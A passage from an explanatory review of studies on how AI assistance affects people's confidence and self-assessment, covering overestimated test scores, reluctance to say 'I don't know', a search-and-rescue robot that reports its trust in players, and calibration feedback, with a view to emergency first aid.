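| Without ChatGPT, second experiment | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People scored about 3.5 points higher with ChatGPT and overestimated their scores by about the same amount. They still scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65.

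HIIT titled its news release about the study *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which claims more than this evidence supports. In the second experiment, people without ChatGPT overestimated their scores just as much. Overestimation appeared larger with ChatGPT in the first experiment, but the comparison group came from a different study. The second experiment's comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people working without ChatGPT and only five of the 250 working with it, mostly for finishing too quickly.

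ChatGPT appears to have improved people's answers but not their ability to judge how good those answers were. In the second experiment, people gave a right answer a higher confidence rating than a wrong one about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without it, where chance would be 50%. The 22 best performers in the first experiment also overestimated their scores, guessing 17.7 on average when they had all scored 16.

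### Mistaking the AI's ability for one's own

Before the first experiment, participants expected to get 16.0 of the 20 questions right with ChatGPT. Afterwards, they thought they had got 16.5 right. Answering the questions had barely changed their estimate, probably because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

Participants also thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right on its own, about four more than it did. At least one person must have entered an impossible number above 20, but the average was about the same in the groups with no sign of such errors. Participants overestimated ChatGPT by about as much as they overestimated themselves. Someone who copies an AI's answers gets the AI's score, so if they misjudge its accuracy, they will misjudge their own score too.

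When asked how they had used ChatGPT, 145 of the 246 participants described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. HIIT reports that most users rarely sent more than one message per question. The paper's total averages 2.4 messages per question, so a minority must have sent many more.

Knowing more about AI did not seem to help people estimate their own scores. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (the correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second). That accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so one of the researchers overstates it in the news release by calling it "a very striking effect". The questionnaire relied on people's own ratings of their knowledge, and someone who overrates their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test score.

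Receiving AI advice can itself make people more confident. In one experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned events such as a camping trip and could ask for ChatGPT's advice. The researchers had removed a key step from that advice. Those who took it wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss important information. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people received advice, and those who did became more confident in both the AI and themselves.

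The same could happen with first aid if fluent instructions leave out a step, as ChatGPT's sometimes did in the bleeding experiment.

### Which part of the work people hand over

*Cognitive offloading* means using a tool to do part of one's mental work. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, varied whether an AI supported people's memory, their judgement or both during a diagnostic task. People's confidence matched their accuracy most closely when they worked without help. Those who handed over judgement became overconfident, and those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

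One possible explanation is that people who keep track of the facts while the AI draws the conclusion feel involved enough to take credit for that conclusion. People who leave both tasks to the AI may feel they contributed little, and so doubt a good answer. A caller who describes a casualty and receives a decision from an AI is closer to the first group, although the caller must also carry out the decision.

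People who use AI can also underestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and every group guessed too low on average. The group without AI guessed 0.93 questions too low and the four other groups 0.53 to 0.68 too low, but the differences between groups were not significant. Fernandes and colleagues instead asked people to estimate their scores after the test, and the tests may also have differed in difficulty.

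### Giving up "I don't know"

In an emergency, recognising that one does not know what to do is useful, because it is a reason to call someone who does. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know*", tested whether AI makes people less willing to admit ignorance. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six hard questions about films and could always decline to answer. These are the shares of questions they declined when no money was at stake:

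| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: recorded answers, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% |
| 3: recorded answers, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4: recorded answers, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the fall from 44% to 3% alongside a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%, but these figures come from different experiments. The fall from 44% to 3% is from experiment 1b, which had 310 participants. The accuracy figures combine experiments 2 to 4, and only experiment 2 measured confidence.

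Accuracy fell because the researchers had chosen questions that the AI would get wrong. They asked about small visual details that online text rarely mentions, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They used Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always answered these questions incorrectly, and from experiment 1b onwards they showed people its recorded wrong answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The fall from 27% to 9% therefore doesn't measure how much harm a typical assistant does.

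Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail, so someone whose usual assistant answers film questions well had reason to believe this one. This weakens Marcoccia and colleagues' argument that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool because the advice was wrong.

The payments in experiment 2 help show where people went wrong. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering earned money on average only if they were more than 50% likely to be right.

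People with AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, so it was reasonable for them to answer rather than decline. Their main mistake was the confidence itself, since they were right on only 17% of the questions. They declined 2%, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI were right on 33% and declined 21%, for a loss of about 8 cents. Declining every question would have cost nothing.

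Money made some difference. In experiments 3 and 4, where a reminder of the payments appeared with every question, people with AI declined 7% to 8% of the questions instead of 1% to 2%, and gave more right answers. They still declined far less often than people without AI, who declined about 40%. The researchers have not tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

### A robot that tells people how far it trusts them

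People's ratings of an AI teammate can also differ from results. In the Finnish trauma trial, teams with ChatGPT were rated lower for teamwork but managed the two most urgent problems about as well as the other teams. The Delft experiment measured participants' own ratings and tested what happens when the AI rates the person.

In *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* (Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played a ten-minute search-and-rescue game on a computer. Each worked with a virtual robot to find six victims on a map and carry them to safety. Participants needed the robot's help with some obstacles and with the critically injured victims. They could see only what was close to them, so they and the robot had to tell each other what they had found.

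The robot kept a running estimate of how competent and willing its human teammate was at searching, clearing obstacles and rescuing victims. The estimates rose when a person did things such as asking for help or coming when called, and fell when the person reported a victim who was not there. The researchers randomly assigned people to a version that kept these estimates hidden or to one of five versions that showed them. The table gives group averages where the difference from the hidden version was statistically significant:

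| What the robot showed | Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Robot's score for the person's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its trust (comparison group) | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Short text explanations during play | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Charts with explanations during play | 4.24 | 4.31 | not significant |
| Occasional text summaries | 4.09 | 4.51 | not significant |
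| Occasional charts with explanations | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |
| Coloured bars without explanations | not significant | not significant | 0.80 |

The version that people trusted most did not significantly raise their competence scores, while the bars without explanations raised those scores but not trust or satisfaction. Participants' opinions of the robot were therefore a poor guide to their performance as the robot measured it. No version led people to accept significantly more of the robot's suggestions, so higher trust did not clearly increase reliance.

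The competence score is a weak measure of performance. It rewards behaviour that the robot's designers considered helpful, and some versions told players what that behaviour was. One message thanked the player for announcing a search and said that this had increased the robot's trust. Players may have learned to earn points without rescuing anyone sooner. Centeio Jorge and colleagues recorded how long each mission took but report no difference, and they do not compare the number of victims rescued.

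The gains in trust and satisfaction should also be interpreted cautiously. The satisfaction questionnaire was adapted from one that measures satisfaction with an AI's explanations, which probably favoured the versions that gave explanations. The robot's trust in players was consistently high, so they mostly received favourable messages about themselves. Nobody knows how they would have reacted to repeated messages that the robot did not trust them.

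Each version had only about 20 players, and all the significant differences were with the same comparison group. If that group happened to include people who were harder to please and less skilled at the game, all five versions would have looked better than they were. Most participants were also young and had a computer science background. The game is more like an emergency than a logic test is, because it has a time limit, injured victims and a need to share information, but the players were in no danger and did not have to treat anyone.

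### Correcting people's self-confidence first

If poor self-assessment leads people to misuse advice, one remedy is to correct their self-assessment before they receive the advice. Suppose someone is 80% sure of an answer but is right only 60% of the time when they feel that sure. An AI gives a different answer and accurately states its confidence as 70%. The person will probably keep their own answer, although the AI's is more likely to be right. If they knew their accuracy was 60%, they would have a reason to switch.

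Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested this remedy in three experiments. At least the first asked people to predict a person's income, and it found that they made more errors when their confidence did not match their accuracy. The second, which involved no AI, compared three ways of correcting people's confidence: having them consider why they might be wrong, having them treat each decision as a bet, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Considering why they might be wrong and receiving feedback both worked, but people found feedback less mentally demanding and liked it more.

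Correcting people's confidence before they used AI reduced underreliance and improved their performance, but did not reduce overreliance. This makes sense if most people start out overconfident. Thinking less of their own answers makes them more willing to accept the AI's, but does not help them recognise when the AI is wrong.

The remedy might therefore suit the physicians in the trauma experiment, who mostly kept their wrong answers after the AI gave them the right ones. It is less useful for a bystander who has no plan and already has little confidence.

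A later paper, *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), reported less encouraging results. In its first experiment, 128 people each made 20 income predictions without AI and learned after each one whether they were right. The researchers classed 90.6% of them as overconfident and only one person as underconfident. In a second experiment, 159 new participants did the same exercise, learned whether they were overconfident, and then made 20 more predictions with or without AI.

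Those who continued without AI did not become more accurate or better calibrated. But they may have already improved during the first 20 predictions, and everyone received feedback from the start, so there was no group without feedback to compare them with.

Participants with AI became more accurate. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's advice, final confidence also matched accuracy better than it did among people without AI. But Cau and Spano attribute these gains to people copying the AI's answers and confidence rather than judging its advice carefully. Someone who copies the confidence of a well-calibrated AI will also look well calibrated, but will be confidently wrong when the AI is.

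### Why feedback is hard to get in an emergency

People need to find out how their decisions turned out to notice that they are overconfident. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments finished all 20 questions without learning which they had got wrong, so a confident mistake felt the same as a right answer. People in the film experiments also got no indication that the AI's previous answers had been wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) lists missing feedback and a poor understanding of AI's limits among the reasons people evaluate themselves superficially when they use AI.

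Even with feedback, people need many cases to correct their self-assessment. If someone's true accuracy is 70%, their score on 20 decisions will often fall anywhere from 50% to 90% by chance, so they could easily conclude that they are overconfident when they are not, or the reverse. A nurse or dispatcher might build a useful record over months if someone tells them what happened to their patients, but a bystander cannot.

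Prompting people to reflect on their own thinking may not help them judge their performance more accurately. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, one group received feedback meant to improve self-monitoring, but its members did not predict their scores significantly better than the others did.

Information about the task is likely to help a bystander more than a general correction to their confidence. In the Delft game, the robot told some players during the mission how their actions had affected its trust in them, so they could still change what they were doing. CPR feedback devices likewise give rescuers information while they can still adjust their chest compressions, and a rescuer can follow an instruction to press harder without having an accurate opinion of their own ability.
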